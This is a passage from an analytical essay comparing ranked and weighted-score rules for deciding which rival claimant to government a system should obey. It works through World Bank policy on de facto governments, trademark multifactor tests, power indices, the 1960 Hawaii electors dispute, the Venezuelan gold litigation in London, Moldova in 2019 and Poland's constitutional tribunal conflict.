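| All four signals favor A | 5% | 0.7% |
| Only the court favors B (the invented country) | 5% | 13.5% |

When the signals agree, a single mistake can't change who wins. In the invented country, misjudging any one of A's three signals is enough to make B seem the winner. The score is therefore harder to predict in a conflict like this one than when there is little to dispute.

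### The World Bank's policy on de facto governments

The World Bank regularly has to decide whether to deal with a government that took or kept power by means the constitution doesn't provide for, such as a coup. Its Operational Policy 7.30 covers these cases, as well as countries that have no government. When the policy applies, the Bank pauses payments on existing projects and stops approving new ones.

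World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *An Evaluation of the World Bank Group Strategy for Fragility* describes what happens next. The Bank resumes payments once it has determined that the new government

- is in effective control of the country;
- recognizes the country's past international obligations;
- states that it is willing and able to take on all its predecessors' obligations to the Bank;
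- can ensure that the project or program continues;
- has authorized someone to request the money.

Before making new loans, the Bank weighs five considerations:

- whether lending would expose it to legal or political risks;
- whether the government has effective control and enjoys a reasonable degree of stability and public acceptance;
- whether the government generally recognizes the country's past international obligations;
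- how many countries have recognized the government, particularly neighboring ones;
- what position other international organizations take toward it.

The five conditions for resuming payments work as a checklist. A government that fails one gets no money, however well it does on the other four. The Bank weighs factors against each other only when it considers new loans, and the policy sets no weights for them.

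The policy states that a positive assessment does not mean the Bank approves of the government, but other donors have followed the Bank's decisions anyway. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Engagement in Situations of Conflict* reports that many donors resumed work in Niger after its 2010 coup because the Bank had done so, and that many followed the Bank in staying away from Madagascar after the 2009 coup there. Like the officers in Singh's account, these donors watched what an important player was doing.

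The Bank's own decisions have been hard to predict. The University of Illinois's Cline Center counts 33 successful coups in 24 countries between 2010 and 2023. Policy 7.30 was in force after 15 of them, either because the Bank applied it in response or was already applying it. Five of the other 18 happened in countries where the Bank had no ongoing lending. The remaining 13 include the takeovers in Egypt in 2011 and 2013, Ukraine in 2014 and Bolivia in 2019. The count of 15 may be one too low, because the evaluation's notes contradict each other about Niger in 2010.

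Pauses also vary in length. The Bank applied the policy 15 times in 11 countries between 2020 and January 2025, for a median of six months. In Chad the pause lasted from April to July 2021 (Chelsky, *When the financing stops*). Afghanistan, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen were still under the policy in January 2025.

The evaluators also compared Yemen with Somalia. Yemen is under the policy because its government lacks effective control of the country. Somalia is not, because the Bank assesses effective control only after something else, such as a coup, has triggered the policy.

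Board members, staff and managers told the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group that they saw considerable variation in how the Bank applied the policy. The group concluded that inconsistent interpretation undermined the policy's credibility and that unclear guidance had contributed to perceptions of bias. The Bank's managers disagreed in a written response, saying that outcomes differ because takeovers and constitutions differ. They also said that the report contained some inaccuracies and should not imply that the inconsistency was real.

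### Is weighing to blame?

Most of the variation the evaluators describe arose before the Bank weighed any factors, so the Bank's record is weak evidence that weighing several factors makes decisions unpredictable.

For the 13 coups in countries with ongoing lending, the issue was whether the takeover was unconstitutional and so triggered the policy. When deciding this, the Bank places particular importance on the findings of the country's own legal bodies, such as its supreme court. That part of the process resembles a ranking more than a score.

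The Bank also treats Yemen and Somalia differently because of the trigger. Even if the Somali government controlled no more of its territory than Yemen's does, nothing would trigger an assessment of its control. The policy also doesn't define several important terms, such as effective control and a reasonable degree of stability, so two careful analysts could reach different conclusions about the same country.

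Managers can also make exceptions. After Guinea's coup in 2021, they let payments for the pandemic response continue before the Bank had finished its assessment. During Somalia's election delays in 2021 and 2022, the Bank applied the policy but kept its projects running.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) lists almost the same five considerations for new loans as the World Bank in its *Operational Policy on International Relations* (2017). However, AIIB has no automatic pause for existing loans and can act against those only if the loan agreements give it legal grounds. After the same coup, the World Bank could stop paying for a road while AIIB kept paying for a power station next to it. The difference would come from the World Bank's automatic pause, since both banks would weigh the same facts about new loans.

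Madagascar provides the best evidence against weighing factors case by case. The Bank began to resume payments on existing projects in December 2009, nine months after the coup. It allowed no new lending until November 2012, when it allowed a little for emergencies, and it did not fully return until January 2014. The long delay therefore affected new loans, which the Bank decides on by weighing a list of factors. Several staff members blamed geopolitics and senior managers who wanted to make an example of the country. Those managers had plenty of room to do so because the list had no weights, and fixed weights would have reduced it.

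The delay hurt Madagascar. According to the Bank's own analysis, the country's poverty rate rose by 10 percentage points during the crisis, partly because it lacked outside finance.

The evaluators didn't estimate how much of the inconsistency came from weighing. Judging by the cases they describe, I think more of it came from the trigger and the undefined terms. Replacing the five considerations with a ranking would not solve those problems, because someone would still have to define a coup and effective control. In its new strategy for fragile countries, the World Bank (2026) promises to replace the procedures that accompany the policy. The changes are meant to clarify roles, processing and requirements, and to make the policy's application "clearer, more transparent, and more predictable".

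### What trademark judges do with a list of factors

American trademark law offers more evidence about weighing itself, because judges have applied its lists of factors hundreds of times. A company infringes a trademark if its mark is likely to confuse customers about who made the goods. Each of the thirteen federal appeals circuits has a test for this, typically with six to thirteen factors. The factors include how similar the marks are, how closely related the products are, whether customers have actually been confused and, in most circuits, whether the defendant intended to deceive. Courts say that no single factor is decisive and that the list "is not a scorecard".

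In *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, Beebe (2006) tested these statements against all 331 reported district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of such a test. He recorded what the judges found on each factor and who won the test overall. He then used classification trees, which repeatedly split the cases by whichever finding best separates the two outcomes.

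A few findings settled the result, even though the judges weighed almost every factor on their lists. On average, they skipped fewer than 10% of the listed factors, and they considered an unlisted factor in only six opinions. If a judge found that the similarity of the marks did not favor confusion, the plaintiff lost the test. A finding that the similarity of the products did not favor confusion was almost as decisive. If the judge found bad faith, the plaintiff won the test.

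Findings on the other factors tended to match the result, a pattern Beebe calls a "stampede". He concludes that judges decide on a few core factors and then adjust their findings on the rest to support the result, especially when they find infringement. *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (2022) also reports that courts analyze only a handful of factors or fold some into others.

Beebe connects this behavior to the "fast and frugal" rules that Gigerenzer's group studies, which include the ranking rule Take The Best. Judges who said they were weighing a list of factors behaved more as if they were following an unpublished ranking. A lawyer who knew their habits could probably predict the outcome of a case fairly well, but a client who relied on the official test would put too much weight on factors that hardly mattered.

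The judges' written opinions don't show how they reached their decisions. Some factors may also have favored the same party simply because the facts supported that party on each one. For example, a company that copies a rival's mark in bad faith probably uses a similar mark and sells similar products.

The same thing could happen in a dispute over government. An official who has already decided to obey A can find reasons to record recognition as favoring A and to describe control as unclear. Fixed weights don't prevent this, because biased inputs produce a biased sum. Beebe quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's objection to tests that ask a judge to take a heap of factors and "slice and dice to taste". Fixed, public weights limit that kind of discretion, because officials can no longer choose how much each factor counts in each case.

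### How published weights can mislead

People can still misread published weights. In the score for the invented country, certification has 27% of the total weight and effective control has 8%, but the two matter equally when all four signals favor a claimant. A reader would naturally assume from the weights that certification matters more than three times as much.

In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each member's power in committees whose members have different numbers of votes. The same method can measure the power of a signal. It adds the signals to one claimant's side one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one signal turns a losing total into a winning one. A signal's power is the share of orders in which it does so.

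Four signals can arrive in 24 orders. The court's signal and any one other are enough to win, but without the court's, all three others are needed. The court's signal therefore completes the winning total when it arrives second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. The other three signals are interchangeable, so each completes it in four of the remaining 12. A signal's power is the share of orders in which it completes the total, which is 1/2 for the court's and 1/6 for each of the others.

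The table also shows what happens if the designer lowers the court's assumed reliability from 0.90 to 0.88.

| Signal | Weight (court at 0.90) | Share of total weight | Power | Weight (court at 0.88) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 2.20 | 43% | 1/2 | 1.99 | 1/3 |
| Certification | 1.39 | 27% | 1/6 | 1.39 | 1/3 |
| Recognition | 1.10 | 22% | 1/6 | 1.10 | 1/3 |
| Effective control | 0.41 | 8% | 1/6 | 0.41 | 0 |

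The court's weight falls by less than a tenth, but its power falls by a third. Certification and recognition together now outweigh the court and control by 12 to 11. A claimant favored by any two of certification, recognition and the court therefore wins, and control never changes the result when all four signals favor someone. Someone comparing the two sets of weights would probably not notice how much had changed.

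The index shows that the weights are a poor guide to the score's results. It doesn't show how often each signal would decide a real dispute, because it treats every order as equally likely.

Defenders of the score can reply that anyone can recompute it. With the weights and the four facts, a journalist or a bank clerk can add up the total and check the output. Nobody can do that with the World Bank's five considerations or with a trademark judge's list. The designer can also publish the results instead of leaving readers to interpret the weights. With the court at 0.90, the whole score comes down to four instructions:

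1. If the court has ruled, obey the claimant it favors, unless certification and recognition both favor the rival and control does not favor the court's choice.
2. If the court has not ruled, obey the certified claimant, unless recognition and control both favor the rival.
3. If nobody has certified a winner either, obey the claimant whom recognition favors.
4. If recognition favors neither claimant, obey the one in effective control.

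An officer could learn these instructions, but "obey the court first" is easier to remember and requires less information. Once the court has ruled, its ruling is enough to predict the ranking. If each of the four signals favors a claimant and the assumed reliabilities hold, a person who checks the signals from the top down needs about 2.4 of them on average to predict the score. In the invented country, that person would need to check all four.

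To recompute the score, people also have to agree on the inputs, so the designer has to publish the threshold for recognition along with the weights. Under a ranking, that threshold matters only when the court and the electoral commission are silent. Under either design, somebody has to define effective control in writing before the dispute begins. The World Bank has not done this for its own policy.

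## How each design responds as a dispute develops

The comparisons so far use the signals from a single day, but in a real dispute the signals arrive one at a time. A commission may certify a winner within days, foreign governments take longer to respond, a court may need a month, and control of the ministries can change overnight. Even if the two designs agree at the beginning and end of a dispute, they can have the central bank's system obey different presidents in between.

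### One dispute in four steps

Suppose the signals have the same factors as before (9 for the court, 4 for certification, 3 for recognition and 1.5 for control), and neither claimant has clear control at first.

| Day | Event | Odds on A | Probability that A is entitled | Score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commission certifies A | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | A | A |
| 10 | Most foreign governments recognize A | 12 to 1 | 0.92 | A | A |
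| 30 | The supreme court rules for B | 12 to 9 | 0.57 | A | B |
| 50 | A loses the struggle for control to B | 12 to 13.5 | 0.47 | B | B |

The ranking stops favoring A on the day of the ruling, and the score does so 20 days later, when A loses control. The ruling lowers the probability that A is entitled to govern by 35 percentage points but leaves it above one half, so the score still favors A. The loss of control is the score's weakest signal and lowers the probability by only 10 points, but this takes it below one half.

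If A had controlled the ministries from the start, the first three probabilities would be 0.86, 0.95 and 0.67. The last would still be 0.47, because the factor of 1.5 moves from A's side to B's when A loses control to B.

The order in which the signals arrive affects what the system does before it reaches its final output, but not the output itself, under either design. If the court had ruled for B on day 1, a system using the ranking would never have obeyed A, but one using the score would still have obeyed A from day 10, when recognition put A ahead by 12 to 9, until day 50. With the ruling on day 30, A has a month to give orders under the ranking and seven weeks under the score.

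### What each design rewards

On day 10, B is behind by 12 to 1. Under the ranking, B should go to court, because a favorable ruling is enough to win and seizing the ministries would achieve nothing. Certification and recognition both favor A, but courts sometimes err, so with these reliabilities B has a 16% chance of a favorable ruling, which is better than the 12 to 1 odds.

Under the score, B needs both the court's ruling and control of the ministries to win, and the chance of getting both honestly is 8%. Control alone would leave A ahead by 8 to 1, so there is little point in fighting for the ministries on day 10. After the ruling, A leads by only 1.33 to 1, so control decides the result. The ruling was meant to settle the dispute, but it gives both claimants a reason to seize the ministries, as any close score does.

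Most people would rather have claimants go to court than recruit soldiers, which counts in favor of the ranking. But the ranking also rewards delay. The system obeys A until the court rules, so each adjournment gives A more time in charge of the reserves. A deadline for the court, like the 14 days in Kenya, limits how long A can benefit. The score gives A less reason to stall in this example, because the ruling alone doesn't remove him.

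### Rulings and reports that may not last

The ruling on day 30 came from a supreme court. Often the first ruling comes from a lower court, and the loser appeals. A score can allow for this by giving the ruling less weight. Let *p* be the reliability of the final ruling and *c* the chance that the final ruling will differ from the one the system has now. If *c* is the same whichever claimant is entitled, the current ruling has a reliability of

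*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

With *p* = 0.90 and one ruling in five overturned, this comes to 0.74, and the factor falls from 9 to about 2.8. A lower court's ruling for B on day 30 would then leave A ahead by 4.2 to 1.

A ranking can't give a ruling partial force, so the designer has to choose between three imperfect treatments:

- If every ruling counts as soon as a court issues it, the output can change with each appeal.
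- If only final rulings count, the certificate decides in the meantime, and the system may obey the wrong person for months.
- If an appeal suspends the ruling, the loser can undo it by filing a document.

A hold until the last appeal ends avoids sudden changes, but it lets the losing side prolong the hold. Any treatment the designer chooses needs a time limit.

The same formula works for old reports. Suppose that on day 50 the latest report, which puts B in control of the ministries, is several weeks old, and there is a 30% chance that control has since passed to A. The report's reliability falls from 0.60 to 0.54 and its factor from 1.5 to 1.17, so A stays ahead by 12 to 10.6. Every signal therefore needs a date, and the designer has to decide how quickly each kind loses reliability.

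A signal can change in the middle of a case, as it did in an English dispute over goods that the Soviet government had seized. Lord Lloyd-Jones (2021), in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”*, recounts that the trial judge sided with the original owner because the Foreign Office's guarded letters did not satisfy him that Britain had recognized the Soviet government. Before the appeal, the Foreign Office certified that Britain now recognized it. The Court of Appeal treated the certificate as conclusive and held that the seizure was the act of a sovereign state, which reversed the ruling on who owned the goods.

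### How often the answer changes

The score can switch more often than the ranking, even if no signal changes once it is given. Suppose the commission certifies A, the court rules for B, foreign governments recognize A anyway, and B then takes control. The score picks A, B, A and B in turn, while the ranking switches only once, when the court rules.

That is the worst case for the score with these weights. If the signals arrive in the order of the timeline and are as reliable as assumed, the ranking switches 26 times per 100 disputes and the score about 21 times. If every order is equally likely, the ranking switches 35 times and the score 39 times. These differences are too small to be a good reason for choosing one over the other.

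Signals that keep changing matter more than signals that change once, because they can make a design switch repeatedly between claimants. In the invented country, where certification, recognition and control all favor A, the score stays with A however often the courts reverse each other, while a ranking that follows the latest ruling changes every time. After day 30 of the timeline, if the army changes sides every week, the score switches every week while the ranking stays with B.

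Repeated switching is itself harmful because each claimant has a reason to issue as many orders as possible before the next change, and the staff may spend their time reversing the previous week's appointments.

### Orders that nobody can take back

Each design's answer depends only on current signals, not on what the system did earlier. This hardly matters for a salary payment or a temporary appointment, because the next president can correct a mistake.

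But suppose A orders the central bank on day 12 to move its reserves to an account abroad. Both designs favor A at that point, at odds of 12 to 1, but will favor B by day 50. If the system obeys the order, the money will be gone by then.

Under the ranking, the system has a clear reason to wait, because a court is about to rule and there is a 16% chance that the ruling will change the output. Under the score, a ruling for B would still leave A ahead by 12 to 9, so it can't change the output by itself. If the system can only choose between A and B, it has no reason to wait for the ruling, even though that is the most reliable of the four signals. If it can also hold, it has a reason to wait, because odds of 12 to 9 are too close for an irreversible act.

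The system also needs a way to determine how long to wait. The earlier calculation treated every hold as a fifth as harmful as a mistake, but in practice the harm grows with time. Suppose each month of holding does a hundredth as much harm as sending the reserves to the wrong claimant. On day 12, the risk that A is the wrong claimant is 1 in 13, or 7.7%, so even if the court never errs, waiting for its ruling is justified only if it takes less than eight months. On day 30, the risk is 43%, which could justify a wait of up to 43 months.

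If a correction arrives after its deadline, the system may have to act on a result that everyone knows is wrong.

### Hawaii, 1960

Hawaii came close to this in its first presidential election. The initial count put Richard Nixon ahead of John F. Kennedy by 141 votes, and on November 28, 1960, the acting governor certified the three Republican electors. The Democrats went to court and obtained a recount.

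The recount was still going on when the electors had to vote on December 19. The Republican electors, who had the governor's certificate, voted for Nixon. The Democratic electors voted for Kennedy the same day without a certificate. On December 30 a state judge ruled that Kennedy had won by 115 votes, and on January 4 the governor, a Republican, signed a new certificate for the Democratic electors.

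Congress counted the votes two days later, with Nixon presiding as vice president. He proposed counting Hawaii's votes for Kennedy but said he did not mean to set a precedent, and no one objected. Conceding Hawaii was easier because Kennedy had enough votes to win without it.

Only two of the four signals apply to a dispute over a state's electors. Until December 30, both designs favor Nixon's electors because of the certificate. The court's ruling that day switches both to Kennedy's electors, since the court outweighs the certificate by 9 to 4. When the governor withdraws the first certificate, Kennedy's lead under the score grows to 9 to 1. The second certificate adds nothing, because the governor issued it because of the ruling.

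A system using the 4-to-1 margin for action derived earlier would have waited until January 4 and then accepted Kennedy's electors, two days before the count. It could have waited that long because both groups had cast their votes on the required day and Congress could still choose between them.

Under the 2022 law, the correction would probably not have counted. By today's schedule, the electors would have met on December 20, so the cut-off for court orders would have been December 19. The judge ruled on December 30. Nixon's certificate would have been conclusive unless a federal court found a breach of federal law, and a state's counting error normally isn't one. Congress could have rejected Nixon's three votes if both houses agreed, but that would not have given them to Kennedy.

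Defenders of the cut-off can answer that it changes how courts behave. A judge who knew that a ruling would have no effect after December 19 might have finished the recount sooner. That may be right for a recount in one small state, but the deadline doesn't make votes quicker to count. The law gives up some accuracy so that the country knows by January who its next president is.

### Venezuela's gold in London

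The dispute over Venezuela's gold has no such deadline. The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of it for Venezuela's central bank. In 2018 the Bank of England refused a request to withdraw part of the gold, citing rules against money laundering, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). The dispute soon shifted to who was entitled to request a withdrawal.

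In January 2019 Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly announced that President Nicolás Maduro had usurped his office and that its own leader, Juan Guaidó, was interim president. Britain recognized Guaidó on February 4. In July Guaidó appointed a board to manage the central bank's assets abroad. A week later Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, annulled the appointment. Maduro's board kept running the bank in Caracas.

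Banks in London now had instructions from two boards. Deutsche Bank owed the central bank about $120 million from a gold swap, and in May 2019 it asked a court to appoint receivers to look after the money. A year later Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for ignoring its instructions, and the Bank asked the court whose instructions it should follow. Lord Justice Males (2020) records in *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board* that both banks stayed neutral and undertook to pay as the court directed. In effect, they were holding the assets until the court decided.

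### One voice

Under the "one voice" principle, English courts must accept as conclusive the British government's statement that it recognizes someone as a foreign head of state. Lord Atkin explained in a 1939 case, quoted by Lloyd-Jones, that "our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter". The rule's origins go back at least to the early nineteenth century, when the City of Berne sued the Bank of England after a revolution in Switzerland.

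The courts took almost three years to settle what a single statement by the British government meant, though it is hard to imagine a simpler signal. In July 2020 the High Court held that Britain had recognized Guaidó and therefore not Maduro. In October the Court of Appeal disagreed. Britain still received Maduro's ambassador and kept its own in Caracas, and it had refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. Lord Justice Males thought Britain might therefore recognize Guaidó as the person entitled to be president and Maduro as the person actually exercising the powers. The case was sent back so that a judge could ask the Foreign Office whether it did.

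In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed this part of the decision. Lloyd-Jones held that judges should read the government's statement, ignore its conduct, and ask the Foreign Office if the statement is unclear. The Foreign Office had meanwhile confirmed that Britain did not recognize Maduro for any purpose.

The judgment also explains that the statement is conclusive because a court needs to know whether the British government recognizes someone, and the government can't be mistaken about that. Lloyd-Jones therefore rejected Lord Sumner's 1924 view that such statements were merely the best evidence of a foreign ruler's status. The earlier distinction between evidence and decisions applies here to recognition instead of a court ruling.

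English courts rank British recognition first and weigh other factors only when the government has made no statement, as Mr Justice Hobhouse did in the Somali rice case. A designer could have the system treat its top-ranked signal the same way, relying on the issuer's formal statement rather than inferring a position from the issuer's behavior, and asking the issuer if there is any doubt. But the system may then have to ignore a good deal of evidence that the statement no longer matches the facts.

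### What the Venezuelan judgments were worth

Britain's recognition of Guaidó as Venezuela's president did not settle who controlled the gold. English courts normally don't question a recognized president's official acts in his own country, but Venezuela's highest court had annulled Guaidó's appointments. An English court that followed that ruling would not be interfering in Venezuela's affairs. The UK Supreme Court sent the question of whether to follow it back to the Commercial Court, but held that English courts could not follow a Venezuelan judgment that depended on Guaidó not being president, because that would contradict the British government's recognition of him.

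In *Deutsche Bank v Venezuela*, Mrs Justice Cockerill (2022) refused to recognize the judgments on which Maduro's board relied. English law accepts a foreign judgment as binding on everyone only in a few kinds of case, such as disputes over property in the country that issued the judgment, and she declined to add a new kind. She also held that the judgments conflicted with the one-voice principle because they took Maduro's presidency as their starting point. Guaidó's lawyers had argued by comparison that once Britain had recognized the Soviet government, no English court would have followed a tsarist judge who annulled that government's confiscations. According to Twenty Essex, the chambers of Guaidó's barristers, Cockerill also found flagrant breaches of the right to a fair trial, since his side had received no notice of the Venezuelan hearings.

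Her judgment describes how many of the tribunal's judges were appointed. Maduro's party lost the parliamentary election of December 2015. Before the new deputies took their seats, the outgoing assembly appointed 13 of the tribunal's 32 judges in an extraordinary session, reportedly by a simple majority after three sessions had failed to reach a two-thirds majority. A court-first ranking would have given this tribunal the final decision.

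Guaidó's board had won but did not get the gold. Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) reports that Cockerill allowed Maduro's board to appeal and refused the declarations Guaidó's board wanted.

### When the top signal disappeared

A few months later the opposition's own assembly voted to end the interim government from January 5, 2023. Britain respected the vote and stopped recognizing Guaidó, but did not recognize Maduro in his place. The most important signal in the case therefore became outdated while the appeal was still pending. The Foreign Office wrote to the court that its letter of March 2020, on which the Supreme Court had relied, no longer reflected the government's position, according to Latham & Watkins' *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine*.

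The Court of Appeal then held that changes in Britain's position do not apply retrospectively, as Macfarlanes' *Court of Appeal upholds application of one voice principle* (2023) explains. Guaidó's acts as president while Britain recognized him therefore remained acts of a foreign state. According to Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*, the Commercial Court still had to decide how the case should continue now that Britain recognized neither man.

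A system that switches from one claimant to another needs a rule for orders it has already accepted. The simplest rule lets completed acts stand and requires new approval for unfinished ones. This prevents chaos, but it also rewards a claimant who rushes orders through before the switch.

The case also shows that a long hold may have to be paid for out of the money it protects. Deutsche Bank had been paying the receivers' expenses since 2019, and in 2023 it asked to recover much of that money from the fund they were holding. Maduro's board objected that a foreign state's property is immune from such orders. In *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela*, Mr Justice Bright (2023) found that the board had no arguable case for immunity.

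In January 2026 US special forces captured Maduro, and his deputy Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reports that the White House implicitly approved her appointment. Britain did not recognize the new administration. According to WWBL, its foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, suggested to Parliament on January 5 that the Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England was therefore unlikely to be released, though she added that the Bank makes its own decisions.

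Two earthquakes hit Venezuela in June, and the government wanted the gold for rebuilding. In August, according to MercoPress' *Venezuela's government and opposition agree to renew the Supreme Court* (2026), it reached two agreements with part of the opposition, one to seek the gold together and another to restart the process of renewing the Supreme Tribunal. The opposition delegation represented the National Assembly elected in 2015, which had made Guaidó interim president.

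On December 7 the two delegations agreed that the central bank was the "only legitimate authority" over the gold and said they had notified the British court, according to La Verdad's *Chavismo y oposición aprueban que el BCV disponga del oro retenido* (2026). The gold was still in London the next day, when Martinez reported in *UK Leaves Venezuela Gold Fight to Courts* (2026) that Britain said it could not intervene and had pointed both camps to the legal process.

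Martinez's *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (2026) reports that the value of Venezuela's gold in London had roughly doubled since the 2022 judgment, to about $4 billion. The gain during the hold was luck, and it was of little use to people who needed houses after the earthquakes.

### What each design would have picked

An AI system in a Venezuelan ministry would have faced the same two presidents as the Bank of England, but under different rules. In 2019 the tribunal supported Maduro, the electoral council had declared him the winner of the 2018 election, and he controlled most of the state. Guaidó had only recognition, and many governments still recognized Maduro. In the table, Guaidó gets full credit for recognition, to show his best case. The last column shows the result if the designer decides that the tribunal and the electoral council would have backed Maduro no matter who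 was entitled to govern, so that neither signal carries any information.

| From | English law | Court-first ranking | Score | Either design without the court and certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019: Britain and others recognize Guaidó | Guaidó | Maduro | Maduro, 18 to 1 | Guaidó |
| January 2023: the interim government ends | No recognized president, so the facts decide | Maduro | Maduro, 54 to 1 | Maduro |
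| January 2026: US forces capture Maduro | No recognized president, so the facts decide | Rodríguez, by control | Rodríguez, 1.5 to 1 | Rodríguez |

The last row assumes that the rulings and the certificate in Maduro's favor don't carry over to his deputy, Rodríguez, and that recognition favors neither side. A new ruling naming her would put her further ahead under both designs.

The ranking and the score agree in every row. The London litigation produced four major rulings between 2020 and 2022, but none would have changed either output, because a British court is not the competent court for Venezuela's presidency. The result in the first row depends on whether the designer trusts the tribunal and the electoral council. Neither design picks Guaidó unless the designer removes both signals. If only the tribunal is removed, the certificate decides the ranking, and certification and control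 outweigh recognition by 6 to 3 in the score.

The Bank of England and a ministry in Caracas could also have been right to obey different people at the same time. Guaidó's board never claimed control of the central bank's assets inside Venezuela. An order of priority that suits a bank abroad can be wrong for an official at home, so designers need a separate rule for each.

The agreements of 2026 raise a problem that neither design covers. If Venezuela appoints new judges to its tribunal, someone has to decide whether the old judges' rulings still count. This is urgent under a ranking, because it places those rulings above all other signals and the new judges may take years to reconsider them.

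The claimants may also agree on a particular order while still disagreeing about who governs. Neither design takes such agreement as an input, and a system that has to identify the president first could block a payment that both sides want. An order signed by both claimants could go ahead without settling who governs, provided the system can verify that the signers represent both sides. Whether they would is uncertain in Venezuela because only part of the opposition has joined the talks.

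## Designs that combine ranking and weighing

A system that follows a strict ranking will obey a captured court, and one that uses a score can let soldiers decide a close result. A designer who dislikes both outcomes has several ways to follow the ranking in ordinary cases and weigh the signals, or hold, where the ranking is likely to fail. The calculations below use the same assumed reliabilities as before.

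### A ranking with entry tests

In this design, a court ruling takes first place only if it meets conditions that someone wrote down before the dispute. For example:

- the law in force before the dispute gave this court power over this kind of case;
- the judges held their posts before a fixed date;
- both claimants had notice of the hearing and a chance to argue;
- no appeal is still possible.

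If the ruling passes all four tests, the system follows it. If it clearly fails one, the system ignores it and moves on to the certificate. If it is unclear whether the ruling passes, the system holds. In the invented country, the output is B if the ruling passes, A if it fails and a hold if there is doubt. The English judge applied this kind of test when refusing to recognize the Venezuelan tribunal's judgments, partly because one side had no notice of the hearings.

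The tests are meant to identify captured courts. Suppose the court is sound in nine disputes out of ten and right in 95% of those, but captured in the tenth and then right only 45% of the time. Overall, it is still right in 90% of disputes. With perfect tests, the ranking picks the right claimant in 93.5% of disputes, and a score that used the same tests would do about as well. If the tests are wrong about one court in ten, the ranking's accuracy falls to 91.8%. If they are wrong about more than roughly one in five, the ranking is more accurate without them. These figures are optimistic, because a claimant who has captured the court has probably also put pressure on the electoral commission.

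Moldova had two governments for about a week in June 2019. *The functioning of democratic institutions in the Republic of Moldova* (Vareikis and Blondin, 2019), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes the events. The February election produced no majority, and the constitution allowed three months to form a government. On June 7 the Constitutional Court ruled that this meant 90 days and that the time ran out at midnight. The next day two rival blocs formed a coalition, and parliament made Maia Sandu prime minister with 61 of its 101 votes. The court declared this unconstitutional. When the president refused to dissolve parliament, the court suspended him and gave his powers to the incumbent prime minister, Pavel Filip.

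The court and the police backed Filip. Five European governments signaled support for Sandu, and the certified result favored neither because nobody had won a majority. A ranking that puts the court first picks Filip, and so does the weighted score, by 13.5 to 3. But the court had decided five cases in a weekend, all brought by the same representatives of Filip's party, with no one representing the president or parliament, according to the expert opinion quoted in ZdG's *Full Venice Commission Opinion* (2019). The ruling therefore fails a test that requires a hearing for both sides. If the ruling is excluded, both designs pick Sandu, provided the five governments' support counts as recognition. Applying the test also doesn't require deciding whether three months means 90 days, which was a question for the judges.

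Even this test left room for argument. The court said it had not invited parliament because parliament did not yet legally exist, although Filip dissolved that same parliament a day later. The Venice Commission's *Republic of Moldova* (2019), the opinion of the Council of Europe's constitutional lawyers, came out on June 21, too late to help. By then Filip's party had been in opposition for a week and the court had repealed its own rulings. A system needs tests that its staff can apply from the record on the day of the ruling.

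### When the dispute moves to the tests

In Poland, the tests themselves are in dispute. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces the conflict to 2015, when an outgoing parliament appointed five judges to the 15-seat Constitutional Tribunal and the next parliament, led by the Law and Justice party, replaced all five. The tribunal found three of the original appointments lawful, but Law and Justice refused to accept this. The government that took office after the 2023 election will not publish the tribunal's rulings, arguing that unlawfully appointed judges taint the whole body. It relies on European judgments, including one in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the tribunal is no longer an independent and impartial tribunal established by law (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026, *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*). Law and Justice replies that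 its appointments were lawful and that a government cannot choose which rulings to accept.

On October 30, 2026, eight judges elected by the current parliamentary majority took over the tribunal and announced that they had suspended its president and his deputy. They then held a general assembly, which needs two thirds of the members. Eight is too few out of 15, but their supporters subtracted the two suspended men and one judge whose appointment they dispute. That leaves 12, and eight is exactly two thirds of 12. The result of a quorum test therefore depends on who counts as a judge, which is what the two sides disagree about.

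A test of proper appointment does no better, because the president had refused to swear in five of the eight and parliament had held its own ceremony instead. The International Commission of Jurists, an organization of judges and lawyers, criticized both the takeover and the president's refusal (Notes From Poland, *International Commission of Jurists criticises takeover of Polish constitutional court*, 2026). In November the Supreme Court joined the dispute by rejecting the government's position (Notes From Poland, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026). Bukowski (2026) concludes in *Poland’s Endless Battle for Justice* that the conflict has left the country without an accepted constitutional arbiter.

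A designer can limit such arguments by recording, before a crisis, the judges' names, the quorum as a number of seats (ten of 15) and who decides a challenge to a judge's place. Later suspensions and appointments would not affect the test, so nobody would gain by rushing them through. This prevents capture during a dispute but preserves any earlier capture, so the choice of date matters a great deal. A list fixed in 2024 would have protected the disputed Polish judges, and one fixed today would invite an argument over which eight or nine people to leave out.

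### Minimum conditions, then weighing

Minimum conditions apply to claimants, unlike entry tests, which apply to signals. A claimant who fails any condition is excluded, however strong the rest of their case, and the system scores those who remain. If only one claimant passes, the system obeys that claimant. If none pass, it holds off on obeying any of them. The World Bank's policy on de facto governments similarly applies a checklist before the weighing.

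One useful condition is that the country's own court or electoral commission has named the claimant. In the invented country, both claimants meet this condition, because the court named B and the commission named A. A then wins on score, 2 to 1.

The condition makes a difference when the court has not ruled. Recognition and control together outweigh certification by 4.5 to 4, so under a plain score a general who has control and foreign recognition can beat the certified winner of an election. The condition excludes him because no domestic institution has named him.

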